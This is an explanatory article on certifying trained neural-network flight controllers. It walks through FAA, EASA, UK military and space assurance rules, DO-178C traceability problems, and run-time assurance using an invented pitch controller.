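# Certifying learned flight controllers: how aviation and space authorities assure control software that was trained, not written

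## How flight control software is approved, and what changes when it is trained

A flight controller is a program that reads an aircraft's sensors, works out how far each control surface should move and sends that command to the actuators, many times a second. Engineers traditionally write such programs by hand, from the equations of motion and a long list of requirements. In a learned flight controller, training determines how sensor readings become commands. An optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a function, usually a neural network, until the function does well on recorded data or in a simulator. The developers then normally freeze those numbers and load the result into the aircraft like any other software.

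A new civil aircraft design needs approval from an airworthiness authority before it enters ordinary service. In the United States that is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The approval covers the software, and because nobody can test complex flight software exhaustively, the authorities closely examine how the developers produced it. They developed their procedures for hand-written code. Much of the process also works for a trained network, except for one intermediate step.

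### From hazard to assurance level

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the functions the aircraft must perform and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They grade each resulting failure condition, which is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the weather. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives five grades and limits how often failure conditions of each grade may occur.

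| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
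| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Engineers calculate the average by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The words "order of" allow some margin, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still be acceptable for a catastrophic condition. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no test programme could check directly whether an aircraft meets the limit. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine. Even if the result is acceptable, designers have to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

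This arithmetic is hard to apply to software. A valve wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that statistical quality control works well for physical devices but does not carry over to software. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. The development assurance level (DAL), in the last column of the table, grades that rigour and in effect replaces a probability that nobody knows how to calculate.

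This stage follows two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body: *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) and *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how safety assessment and development connect. The assessment gives the system designers a severity and a probability target for each failure condition. The designers respond with redundancy, monitors and assurance levels, and pass requirements down to the software and hardware teams.

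### What DO-178C demands of the code

The next document down for software is DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA issued in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance, a way to show that a rule has been met. Applicants may propose another means, but those who choose DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the level that the safety process assigned.

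Suppose system engineers want to protect an aircraft's tail from overload. From this goal, the software team derives a high-level requirement that the software never command more than 20 degrees of elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. A designer refines this into low-level requirements, one of which reads "if the computed command exceeds 20, output 20". A programmer can turn that sentence directly into code. This fits DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements, quoted in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information".

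Reviewers then check each step against the one above it. Trace records link every piece of code to a low-level requirement, and from there to a system requirement, so reviewers can spot code that no requirement calls for and requirements that nobody implemented. Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does.

How much of this applies depends on the level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, starting from the least critical software:

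- At level D, developers show that the high-level requirements match the system requirements and that the finished program meets them on the target computer.
- Level C brings in low-level requirements, software architecture and checks on the source code itself.
- Level B adds independence for many checks, so that someone other than the developer makes them.
- Level A extends that independence and requires the strictest measure of test coverage.

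Holloway and Graydon also found that for most objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why meeting them is sufficient. Engineers trust the process largely because software built this way has a good service record. That record is a reasonable basis for continuing to use the process with hand-written code, but it is much less helpful to someone who can't meet an objective and needs to know what a substitute would have to achieve.

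Structural coverage is one place where the reasoning is explicit. Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement called for, and such code might do something unintended. So after running the tests, developers measure how much of the program those tests exercised. At level C every statement must have run, and at level B every decision must also have come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that tests have shown each condition in a decision to affect the outcome independently. Consider this fragment:

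```
if pilot_override or sensor_fault then
    disengage_autopilot;
end if;
```

Three tests achieve MC/DC here:

| pilot_override | sensor_fault | Autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| true | false | disengages |
| false | true | disengages |
| false | false | stays engaged |

The first and third tests differ only in `pilot_override`, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of the second and third tests for `sensor_fault`. The first and third tests alone would satisfy Level B, but they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten `sensor_fault`.

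A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five level A avionics units in which a few decisions had more than 20 conditions and two had at least 36. With 36 inputs, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

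### Training a controller, and where it sits

There are three main ways to obtain a learned controller. One is imitation, in which developers collect pairs of sensor readings x and commands u from a human pilot or an existing controller. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to shrink the average squared gap between the network's command and the recorded one, (1/N) Σ (π_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ)², where π_θ is the function the network computes. Developers often use imitation because the network runs faster than the controller it copies. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a tool from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact neural network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm. With imitation, every example comes with a right answer to compare the network's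 output with. Its well-known weakness in control is that small errors add up, because each slightly wrong command moves the aircraft a little further into situations that the training data covers less well.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded commands. The network flies a simulated aircraft, a formula gives it a numerical reward at each step, and training changes θ to raise the expected total reward over a flight. This can produce manoeuvres that no pilot demonstrated. The reward formula is also the only statement of what the developers wanted, and it is applied in a simulator that may differ from the real aircraft.

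Both methods can end with frozen parameters, but an online-learning controller keeps changing its parameters in flight, for instance to compensate for a damaged wing. After an hour in the air, its function is no longer quite the one the authority examined. The FAA therefore separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it intends to approve only learned systems at first.

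The network's role in flying the aircraft also matters. The inner loop stabilises the aircraft, typically correcting pitch, roll and yaw tens of times a second. The outer loop guides the aircraft along a path by setting the attitude or turn rate for the inner loop to hold. A third layer, above both loops, makes tactical decisions such as whether to abandon a landing, which way to turn to avoid traffic, or how to position against an opponent in air combat. Most learned systems flown so far use learning only in the upper two layers and leave stabilisation to a conventional inner loop.

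This arrangement makes sense because a conventional inner loop can reject a command that would overstress the aircraft, and there are usually seconds or minutes to notice a poor choice of heading. A network in the inner loop has neither protection unless designers add one. Research has also tended to focus on less dangerous functions. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace from 2014 to 2024 and classed only three of the applications as hazardous.

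### The example controller

An invented controller helps to make the difficulty concrete. Picture an uncrewed cargo aircraft whose inner pitch loop is a neural network, trained on the ground and then frozen. The network has six inputs: pitch angle, pitch rate, angle of attack, airspeed, altitude and the pitch angle that the outer loop is asking for. These feed two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the single output is an elevator command, which the network issues 50 times a second. Written out, with x for the six inputs:

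```
h1       = max(0, W1·x  + b1)
h2       = max(0, W2·h1 + b2)
elevator = W3·h2 + b3
```

The operation max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers by zero. Engineers call a unit that does this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are offsets known as biases, and training sets all of them:

- first hidden layer: 6 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 448
- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 4,160
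- output: 64 weights + 1 bias = 65

That makes 4,673 parameters, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. Under the FAA guidance, a condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is catastrophic, and a network with sole command of the elevator could plainly cause one. Applied to this aircraft, that means level A, although with nobody on board, the people at risk are those below, and an authority may grade the harm differently. The network issues 180,000 commands in an hour of flight, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per flight hour allows roughly one in 1.8 × 10¹⁴ commands.

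### Where the chain breaks

The top and bottom of the chain still work when the software is trained. At the top, "Never command more than 20 degrees of elevator" is as good a requirement for a network as for hand-written code, and testers can check it the same way. At the bottom, a competent programmer could write the three lines above as flight code in an afternoon, and "multiply by W1, add b1, replace negatives by zero" is a good low-level requirement for that code. Moving the network from the training computer to the aircraft's own is still a hazard, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of subtle discrepancies between the two, but this kind of problem is familiar.

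The difficulty is with the 4,673 parameters in between, which determine all of the controller's behaviour. Suppose the weight from the 17th unit of the first layer to the 40th unit of the second is −0.0318. A reviewer working to DO-178C should be able to trace that number to a requirement and check that it is correct, but can do neither. No requirement on the controller's behaviour could determine the value, because doubling every weight going into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving every weight coming out leaves the elevator command the same for every possible input. Infinitely many sets of parameters therefore give the same controller. The requirement constrains what all the parameters do together, so there is no smaller part of the network that a trace record could link to it or a reviewer could check against it.

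Hand-written controllers also contain tuned numbers, some of them set by an optimiser. But a gain that multiplies pitch rate has a known purpose (damping the nose's oscillation), textbook methods predict the effect of doubling it, and a typical control law has few enough gains for a person to review them all. Trained controllers differ partly in degree, but the difference is large enough that the same review does not work for them.

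SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards suit machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it found traditional methods alone do not give enough confidence. They add that structural coverage also becomes weak evidence, because a single test can exercise the whole network.

Researchers have looked for ways to keep using DO-178C anyway, such as treating the weights as a parameter data item, the standard's term for a configuration file that the program loads. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) points out that the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. The example controller's six inputs each arrive as a 16-bit number, which gives 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, input combinations. Checking them all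 at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the other route for a level C vision system, declaring the trained network to be the low-level requirements and the software architecture. On paper this restores the chain of traceability, since the code traces exactly to the network. But these "requirements" must still be shown to comply with the high-level ones, and the paper proposes to do that by testing the network. In hand-written software, human review and testing are two separate chances to catch a mistake, whereas here testing has to serve as both. That may be tolerable for a sign classifier at level C, but an authority seems unlikely to accept it for an elevator controller at level A without other evidence to replace the missing review.

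Most of this does not apply at Level D, because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements there. The FAA also does not count source code as part of the approved design data at that level. A developer who can keep a network's failures minor can therefore rely largely on the existing rules, which is why early projects have started there.

As of early December 2026, no civil approval of a learned component in primary flight control was known. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving toward domain-specific requirements and that cockpit AI systems were at the demonstration stage. The nearest precedent is the Collins altitude adviser, for which the FAA agreed to a means of compliance at level D. The pilot decides whether to follow the adviser's recommendations.

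## Settling with the authority which rules apply

Because there is no approved neural controller to copy, the maker of the cargo aircraft has to agree with an authority on what evidence would be enough before starting to collect it. That means settling which body of rules applies, how the authority will classify the network and which means of compliance it will accept. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that, before discussing a detailed approval route, the authority should ask for the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and plans for monitoring the system in service.

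The maker could answer some of this in a page, by stating that the network holds the pitch angle the outer loop commands, within specified ranges of speed, altitude and angle of attack. The maker and the authority will take much longer to agree on the human role and the validation evidence, and the answers depend partly on the authority.

### Agreements for a single project

The certification basis is the list of airworthiness rules that a new aircraft design must satisfy, normally those in force on the date of application. If the design has a novel feature that those rules do not adequately cover, the authority can add a special condition, which binds the applicant like any other rule. The FAA and the applicant record their discussion of such points in an issue paper, and EASA's equivalent is the Certification Review Item (CRI). Either document can also record a new means of compliance.

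Both authorities use these instruments for learned systems. EASA's special condition SC-AI-01, on the trustworthiness of systems based on machine learning, prescribes the agency's December 2021 guidance for AI that assists people. In the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), Patrick Ky, then the executive director, wrote that certification projects were already using the agency's first concept papers through special conditions. He did not name the projects, but they concerned support for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, so they are more a precedent for the procedure than for approving an elevator controller.

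This approach lets an authority act before it has a general rule. But issue papers and CRIs are usually confidential, so later applicants may learn little from earlier applicants' work.

### How EASA would classify the controller

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority people hand over to them. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA describes three main levels:

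- **Level 1** systems assist. They may add to what a person perceives (1A) or help with choosing a decision or action (1B), but the person decides and acts.
- **Level 2** systems can select and carry out actions themselves, while a person oversees them and can override them at any time. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B).
- **Level 3** systems have full authority to decide and act. A person safeguards the system remotely (3A) or takes no part (3B).

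EASA's 2026 conference paper also lists a Level 0, for automated information processing with no link to decisions. The AI level is separate from the DAL. A system that dims the cabin lights without human oversight could be Level 3 and still need very little assurance, while a Level 1 display could need much more because it could mislead a pilot into a fatal mistake.

The Collins altitude adviser fits Level 1 easily. The pitch controller is harder to place because Level 2 requires a person who can override the system at any time. Suppose a remote pilot's link adds one second of delay in total and the pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and react. At 50 commands a second, the network will have issued another 150 elevator commands before the override takes effect.

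The maker could argue that the pilot only needs to oversee the flight path, since nobody checks each elevator movement of a conventional autopilot either. The argument seems reasonable if the pilot can disconnect the network and fly on with a conventional control law, but it is much weaker for an uncrewed aircraft that depends on the network to stay stable. EASA would probably put the example at Level 3A, or at 3B if nobody monitors the flight. The scale suits inner loops poorly because it measures how much of a person's task the machine has taken over, and on many modern aircraft the pilot never did the stabilising.

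A lower AI level would not be enough by itself, because EASA also limits criticality. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a right answer, only where the learned parts contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, the limit is level D. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and that it does not yet have means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The pitch controller is at level A, so it exceeds the limit whichever way the maker trains it.

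The maker also cannot meet the limit by lowering the assurance levels of individual parts. EASA groups the trained model and the conventional items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs into an "AI/ML constituent", and does not allow a lower level for any item inside it. The maker would have to change other parts of the aircraft so that a bad elevator command no longer leads to a catastrophe.

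The use cases in the concept paper also show what EASA had in mind, and none of those for aircraft design and operations stabilises an aircraft in flight. They are a visual landing aid developed with the Swiss company Daedalean, a tool that suggests radio frequencies, a Boeing system for automatic taxiing, and a virtual AI teammate for pilots.

### The proposed European rule and what it leaves out

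A concept paper is guidance, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. The binding rules are to come from a rulemaking task that started from Issue 02. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divide the work into a general framework for trustworthy AI, its acceptable means of compliance, and then changes to the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations EASA lists for amendment include those for initial airworthiness and uncrewed aircraft.

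EASA published the first product of this task, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and the comment period ended in early 2026. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, but EASA left reinforcement learning for a future extension. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) said the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and explores Level 3.

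| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of document | Draft rule | Draft guidance |
| Supervised and unsupervised learning | Covered | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning | Left for later | Covered |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Covered | Covered |
| Level 3 | Not covered | Covered |

A controller trained by reward therefore falls outside the proposed rule. This matters a lot for flight control because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to produce a controller that does more than copy an existing one. The same network, with its 4,673 parameters and three lines of flight code, could fall inside or outside the rule's technical scope depending on how the maker arrived at the parameter values.

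The maker could get around this by training one network by reward, recording its commands in a million simulated situations and training a second network to imitate them. The second network is a product of supervised learning, and every training example has a label. But each label shows only what the first network did, which may not be what a good controller should do. An authority that accepted the second network without examining the first would be relying on a reward formula it had never reviewed. The definition of supervised learning does not rule this out, so the maker should expect the authority to ask where the labels came from and would do better to raise the subject first.

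Issue 03 may eventually help with Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a mefby.vercel.app blog post on the issue's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3 systems. Either a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, or a separate oversight system monitors it in place of a person. The post also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step where an AI system makes operations demonstrably safer overall. The most catastrophic failure conditions would not qualify, so the pitch controller would stay at level A.

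Even a network within the scope of the NPA has no complete rule yet. The NPA proposes a generic framework, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to write it into the regulations for each domain. The agency's September list of recent work included the first notice and Issue 03 but no second notice.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Aircraft makers do not have to satisfy these requirements separately from the aviation rules. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on civil aviation, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The applicant still deals with EASA, and the requirements should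 reach the applicant through aviation rules such as the one EASA has proposed.

The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave late standards and late national authorities as reasons. The high-risk chapter does not apply directly to civil aircraft, so the new date is not a compliance deadline for the pitch controller and mostly takes some pressure off the rulemakers.

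The Omnibus also added a paragraph to the aviation law, the Basic Regulation, that extends the Commission's duty to seven more of its articles. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the new paragraph. Lawmakers described the change as a technical correction. It fills gaps in areas such as aircrew, air operations and aerodromes, but changes little for a flight controller because Article 108 already covered airworthiness and uncrewed aircraft.

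### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA has published no equivalent of EASA's levels. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it aims to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and to avoid describing it as a person. The FAA says AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. It treats questions about how crews work with automation as ordinary human-factors questions unless AI adds a new risk. The roadmap also leaves out the ethics of AI, whereas EASA requires an ethics-based assessment for every application. A maker seeking approval from both would have to write one for the pitch controller to satisfy EASA, though it might be brief.

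The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI. They require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures to an acceptable level, regardless of how its software was produced. But the FAA has no accepted way to show that a learned system complies, because the traceability methods in current software guidance stop working at the trained model.

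The roadmap mainly distinguishes between learned and learning AI. For a learned system, the developer completes the safety assurance as part of the design and repeats it for each retrained version. A company may train a better network on data collected in service, but it can release updates only as fast as it can assure them. For a learning system, the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests that this may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification, and in 2024 it expected the subject to remain in research for more than three years. The example controller has frozen parameters, so it is a learned system and easier to assure.

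The FAA wants to start with learned systems in less critical functions and move up to more critical ones. It names three kinds of initial application: fast approximations of equations that are too slow or difficult to solve in flight, image recognition, and perception of the aircraft's surroundings. A pitch controller trained to imitate an existing control law resembles the first kind, because engineers can compare the network with the original at any input they choose. The FAA has not excluded controllers trained by reward, but their maker would have a harder first meeting with the agency because there is no original for comparison.

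The size of the aircraft may matter even more. The FAA accepts different levels of safety for different kinds of flying, with the strictest for scheduled airlines and the least strict for experimental aircraft and drones. It writes that level D may be appropriate for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could cause loss of control. So a network that needs level A on a large freighter might need only level D on a small drone. For a maker that can build a small version first, this is probably the most useful guidance in the roadmap, because level D removes most of the difficulty of tracing individual parameters.

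The FAA planned several documents to make the process more predictable:

- by the end of 2024, a draft policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a draft memo listing points to discuss with them
- in early 2026, position papers on particular uses, drawing on experience from several projects
- at no stated date, advisory circulars, which are the FAA's usual way of publishing accepted means of compliance

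These are the agency's 2024 targets, so an applicant should ask its FAA project office which drafts the office is using. The FAA presented the roadmap in the context of a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation should make little difference to a certification project, which rests on the airworthiness regulations.

### The joint industry standard

An applicant would normally prefer a published standard to an agreement negotiated from scratch. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE International have been jointly writing one for AI, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Developers would keep using ARP4754B for the system and DO-178C for the code. The new standard is meant to cover the steps between them, including stating the operating conditions, preparing the data, training and checking the model, and handing a frozen model to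 the software team. The working group limited the first issue to supervised learning completed before the system enters service, so it would also exclude a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

The standard was still in development in October 2025, and the FAA's roadmap gave no date for it. Once it is published, each authority must still decide whether to accept it and for which assurance levels. Until an authority accepts it, an applicant can use the standard's methods but must justify each one in an issue paper or CRI.

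### UK military aircraft

Military aircraft come under separate authorities, which can weigh a risk against an operational need. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (MAA/RN/2025/04, issued 10 October 2025) sets out the British position. The notice explicitly covers AI in flight control, propulsion and flight management. It is guidance and adds no legal requirements, but it gives applicants a fairly clear idea of what to expect.

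For a certified aircraft, the maker should raise a Military Certification Review Item, the military counterpart of EASA's CRI, and agree the approach with the authority. The authority points to EASA's Issue 02, the unfinished joint standard and a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. It recommends that early applications use the most suitable training method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, and then keep the model fixed. It also recommends defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the model is meant to work, and using safety monitors developed by traditional methods. Controllers that adapt in flight would bring "significant certification challenges".

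Unlike EASA, the Military Aviation Authority sets no upper limit on the criticality of AI components. It asks designers to reduce that criticality as far as practicable, and concedes that it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve the problems of low-level requirements and verification without relying on the system's architecture. It also warns that testing cannot cover all foreseeable conditions and does not replace development assurance. The maker should therefore assume that the network may behave anomalously and design the aircraft to tolerate this.

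Where a network replaces an existing system, the authority is open to the maker showing that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. This approach would suit the pitch controller, since a conventional controller would supply both the performance target and the flight records. But a network could pass an overall comparison by tracking pitch better than the old control law in 99% of flying, yet do worse near the stall, where the consequences are most serious. The maker and the authority would need to agree in advance that the network must also match the old law in specific conditions, and which conditions those are.

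For uncrewed military aircraft outside full certification, the authority adjusts its scrutiny to the risk the aircraft poses to people. It mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches as possible ways to make up for missing assurance in adaptive systems. A kill switch is a good safeguard over the sea or an empty range, but over a town someone would have to show that the crash it causes is less dangerous than the fault.

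### Uncrewed spacecraft

Spacecraft have no equivalent of a type certificate. European projects mostly follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a collaboration between the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. These standards become binding when a customer writes them into a contract, and the customer can tailor them to the mission. In 2024 ECSS published a handbook on building reliable machine-learning functions and verifying and validating them. ECSS handbooks contain advice rather than requirements, so a supplier cannot demonstrate compliance with one as an aircraft maker can with a rule. The customer and supplier have to choose which parts to use and write them into the contract as requirements.

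On an uncrewed mission, the organisation paying for the spacecraft generally accepts the risk of failure. A space agency can decide at a project review to risk losing a lander because a learned controller makes an otherwise impossible landing possible. No aviation authority could accept such a risk on behalf of the people under a flight path. Space missions that could endanger other people need outside approval. A government considers the danger to the public before permitting a launch or re-entry, and a spacecraft approaching a crewed station must satisfy the station's operators. Deep space is therefore one of the easier places to fly a learned controller, but a successful mission there is weak evidence that such a controller would be safe in an aircraft that flies over towns every day.

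### The example controller under each regime

The table assumes that the maker freezes the network before flight and that losing control of the aircraft would be catastrophic. The last row assumes that the same network steers an uncrewed lander instead.

| Regime | Where the parties record their agreement | What the maker would have to provide | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA | CRI, probably with a special condition | AI level, safety and ethics-based assessments, ODD, learning assurance for the data and model | Level A is above the initial limit, and only draft guidance covers Level 3 or training by reward |
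| FAA | Issue paper, with a special condition if needed | Early disclosure, intended function, failure effects, a tailored case that the model performs as expected | No agreed method for highly critical functions |
| UK military | Military Certification Review Item | Fixed model, ODD, performance targets, conventional monitor, a safety case that states its uncertainty | The rest of the design must contain faults in the network |
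| European uncrewed space mission | Contract and project reviews | Verification evidence chosen with the customer, using the ECSS handbook as advice | The customer must accept the risk to the mission, and governments the risk to the public |

The maker's choice of training method affects the negotiation most at EASA, where it determines whether the proposed rule could ever apply. The size of the aircraft probably matters most at the FAA. Engineers might make both design decisions in the first month of a project, long before anyone contacts the certification office, so an early meeting is more useful for learned controllers than for conventional software.

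### Whether the rules are late or premature

Companies complain that the rules are coming too slowly. In meetings held to prepare the FAA's roadmap, designers told the agency that they had to invent assurance methods and negotiate them one project at a time. The FAA acknowledged that uncertainty about acceptable methods was keeping products off the market. EASA published its first concept paper in December 2021 and took almost four years to propose its first rule, which still leaves out reinforcement learning.

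Suppose the maker of the pitch controller applies for approval in January 2027. An application for a new type normally remains valid for three years, or five for a large aeroplane, so this one would run until January 2030. In July 2024 the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between July 2027 and July 2029. If the methods were not agreed until July 2029, the maker would have about six months to produce evidence using them.

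Others object that regulators are writing rules before anyone knows how to satisfy them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about the learned part. EASA concedes in Issue 02 that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a related objection from the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, to "black box" systems whose processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. Applied strictly, that objection would exclude the pitch controller, because nobody can explain why its arithmetic flies the aircraft well, even though anyone can follow the steps.

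Both complaints have merit, but at different assurance levels. At level D, workable methods already exist, and a slow rule mainly causes delay and expense. At level A, the main obstacle is the lack of such methods. Even if EASA finalised its rule tomorrow and extended it to reinforcement learning, the maker still would not know how to show that the elevator network is safe enough.

The authorities hope to close this gap by gaining experience with less critical systems, but it is uncertain how much of that experience will carry over. When the Collins adviser recommends a poor altitude, a pilot can ignore it. Regulators would learn a lot about managing data and retraining from years of such service, but much less about a network whose mistaken commands reach the elevator within a fiftieth of a second. The FAA lists the step from low-criticality advisers to safety-critical systems among the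 subjects that still need research.

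## Deciding how much authority the network gets

The maker of the cargo aircraft cannot speed up the authorities, but it can reduce how much it needs them to approve. A wrong output from the pitch network is catastrophic only if it moves the elevator far enough, for long enough, and nothing else on the aircraft corrects it. The designers decide how far and for how long the network can move the elevator, and that decision largely determines the cost of the data, tests and proofs that follow. They have three broad choices.

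A network with full authority sends its output straight to the elevator. This design is the simplest to build but the hardest to approve, because the network is assigned level A and all the evidence has to be about the network itself.

With limited authority, a conventional control law computes the elevator command and the network adds a correction, which a line of level A code clamps to a small range:

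```
correction = max(-2, min(2, network(x)))
elevator   = conventional(x) + correction
```

The worst the network can now do is hold 2 degrees of wrong elevator, or swing between −2 and +2 at whatever frequency upsets the aircraft most. Engineers can test both cases by replacing the network with a signal generator, without knowing anything about its weights. If the conventional law keeps the aircraft under control throughout the flight envelope, the network's failures might be classed as major instead of catastrophic. But the clamp also limits the network's helpful corrections to 2 degrees. The force on a deflected surface grows with the square of airspeed, so half a degree at 200 knots has about the same effect as 2 degrees at 100. The clamp therefore has to tighten as airspeed rises, which requires a good airspeed reading.

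The third choice is to give the network full authority under run-time assurance. The network may command any deflection, as long as a conventionally assured monitor determines that a simpler backup controller could still recover the aircraft afterwards.

### How a Simplex design works

The basic form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example from airline service. The 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the older design's envelope.

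Designers start from a limit. Suppose the cargo aircraft's angle of attack must stay below 16 degrees, because the wing stalls beyond that. The aircraft must also stay within the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it within its limits from then on. Outside that set, it may be under the limit now but unable to stay there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will.

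Suppose the backup can slow a nose-up rotation by 20 degrees per second every second, and that detecting the problem, switching and moving the elevator takes 0.1 seconds. Over so short a time, the angle of attack grows roughly as fast as the nose rises. An aircraft pitching up at q degrees per second therefore gains 0.1q degrees before the backup takes effect and another q²/40 while the backup stops the rotation. With α for the present angle of attack, the aircraft is recoverable if

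α + 0.1q + q²/40 ≤ 16

| Pitch rate | Gained during the delay | Gained while stopping | Latest angle of attack for switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5°/s | 0.5° | 0.6° | 14.9° |
| 10°/s | 1° | 2.5° | 12.5° |
| 20°/s | 2° | 10° | 4° |

A monitor that switched at a fixed 12 degrees would be in time at 10 degrees per second, but at 20 degrees per second it would let the aircraft reach 24 degrees.

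Fifty times a second, the system then goes through the same steps:

1. The network and the backup each compute an elevator command from the current sensor readings.
2. The monitor predicts where the network's command would leave the aircraft one cycle later.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the switch passes the network's command to the elevator.
4. If not, the switch passes the backup's command, and keeps doing so until a release condition holds.

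The monitor has to check one cycle ahead, because once the aircraft has left the recoverable set, the backup can no longer guarantee a recovery.

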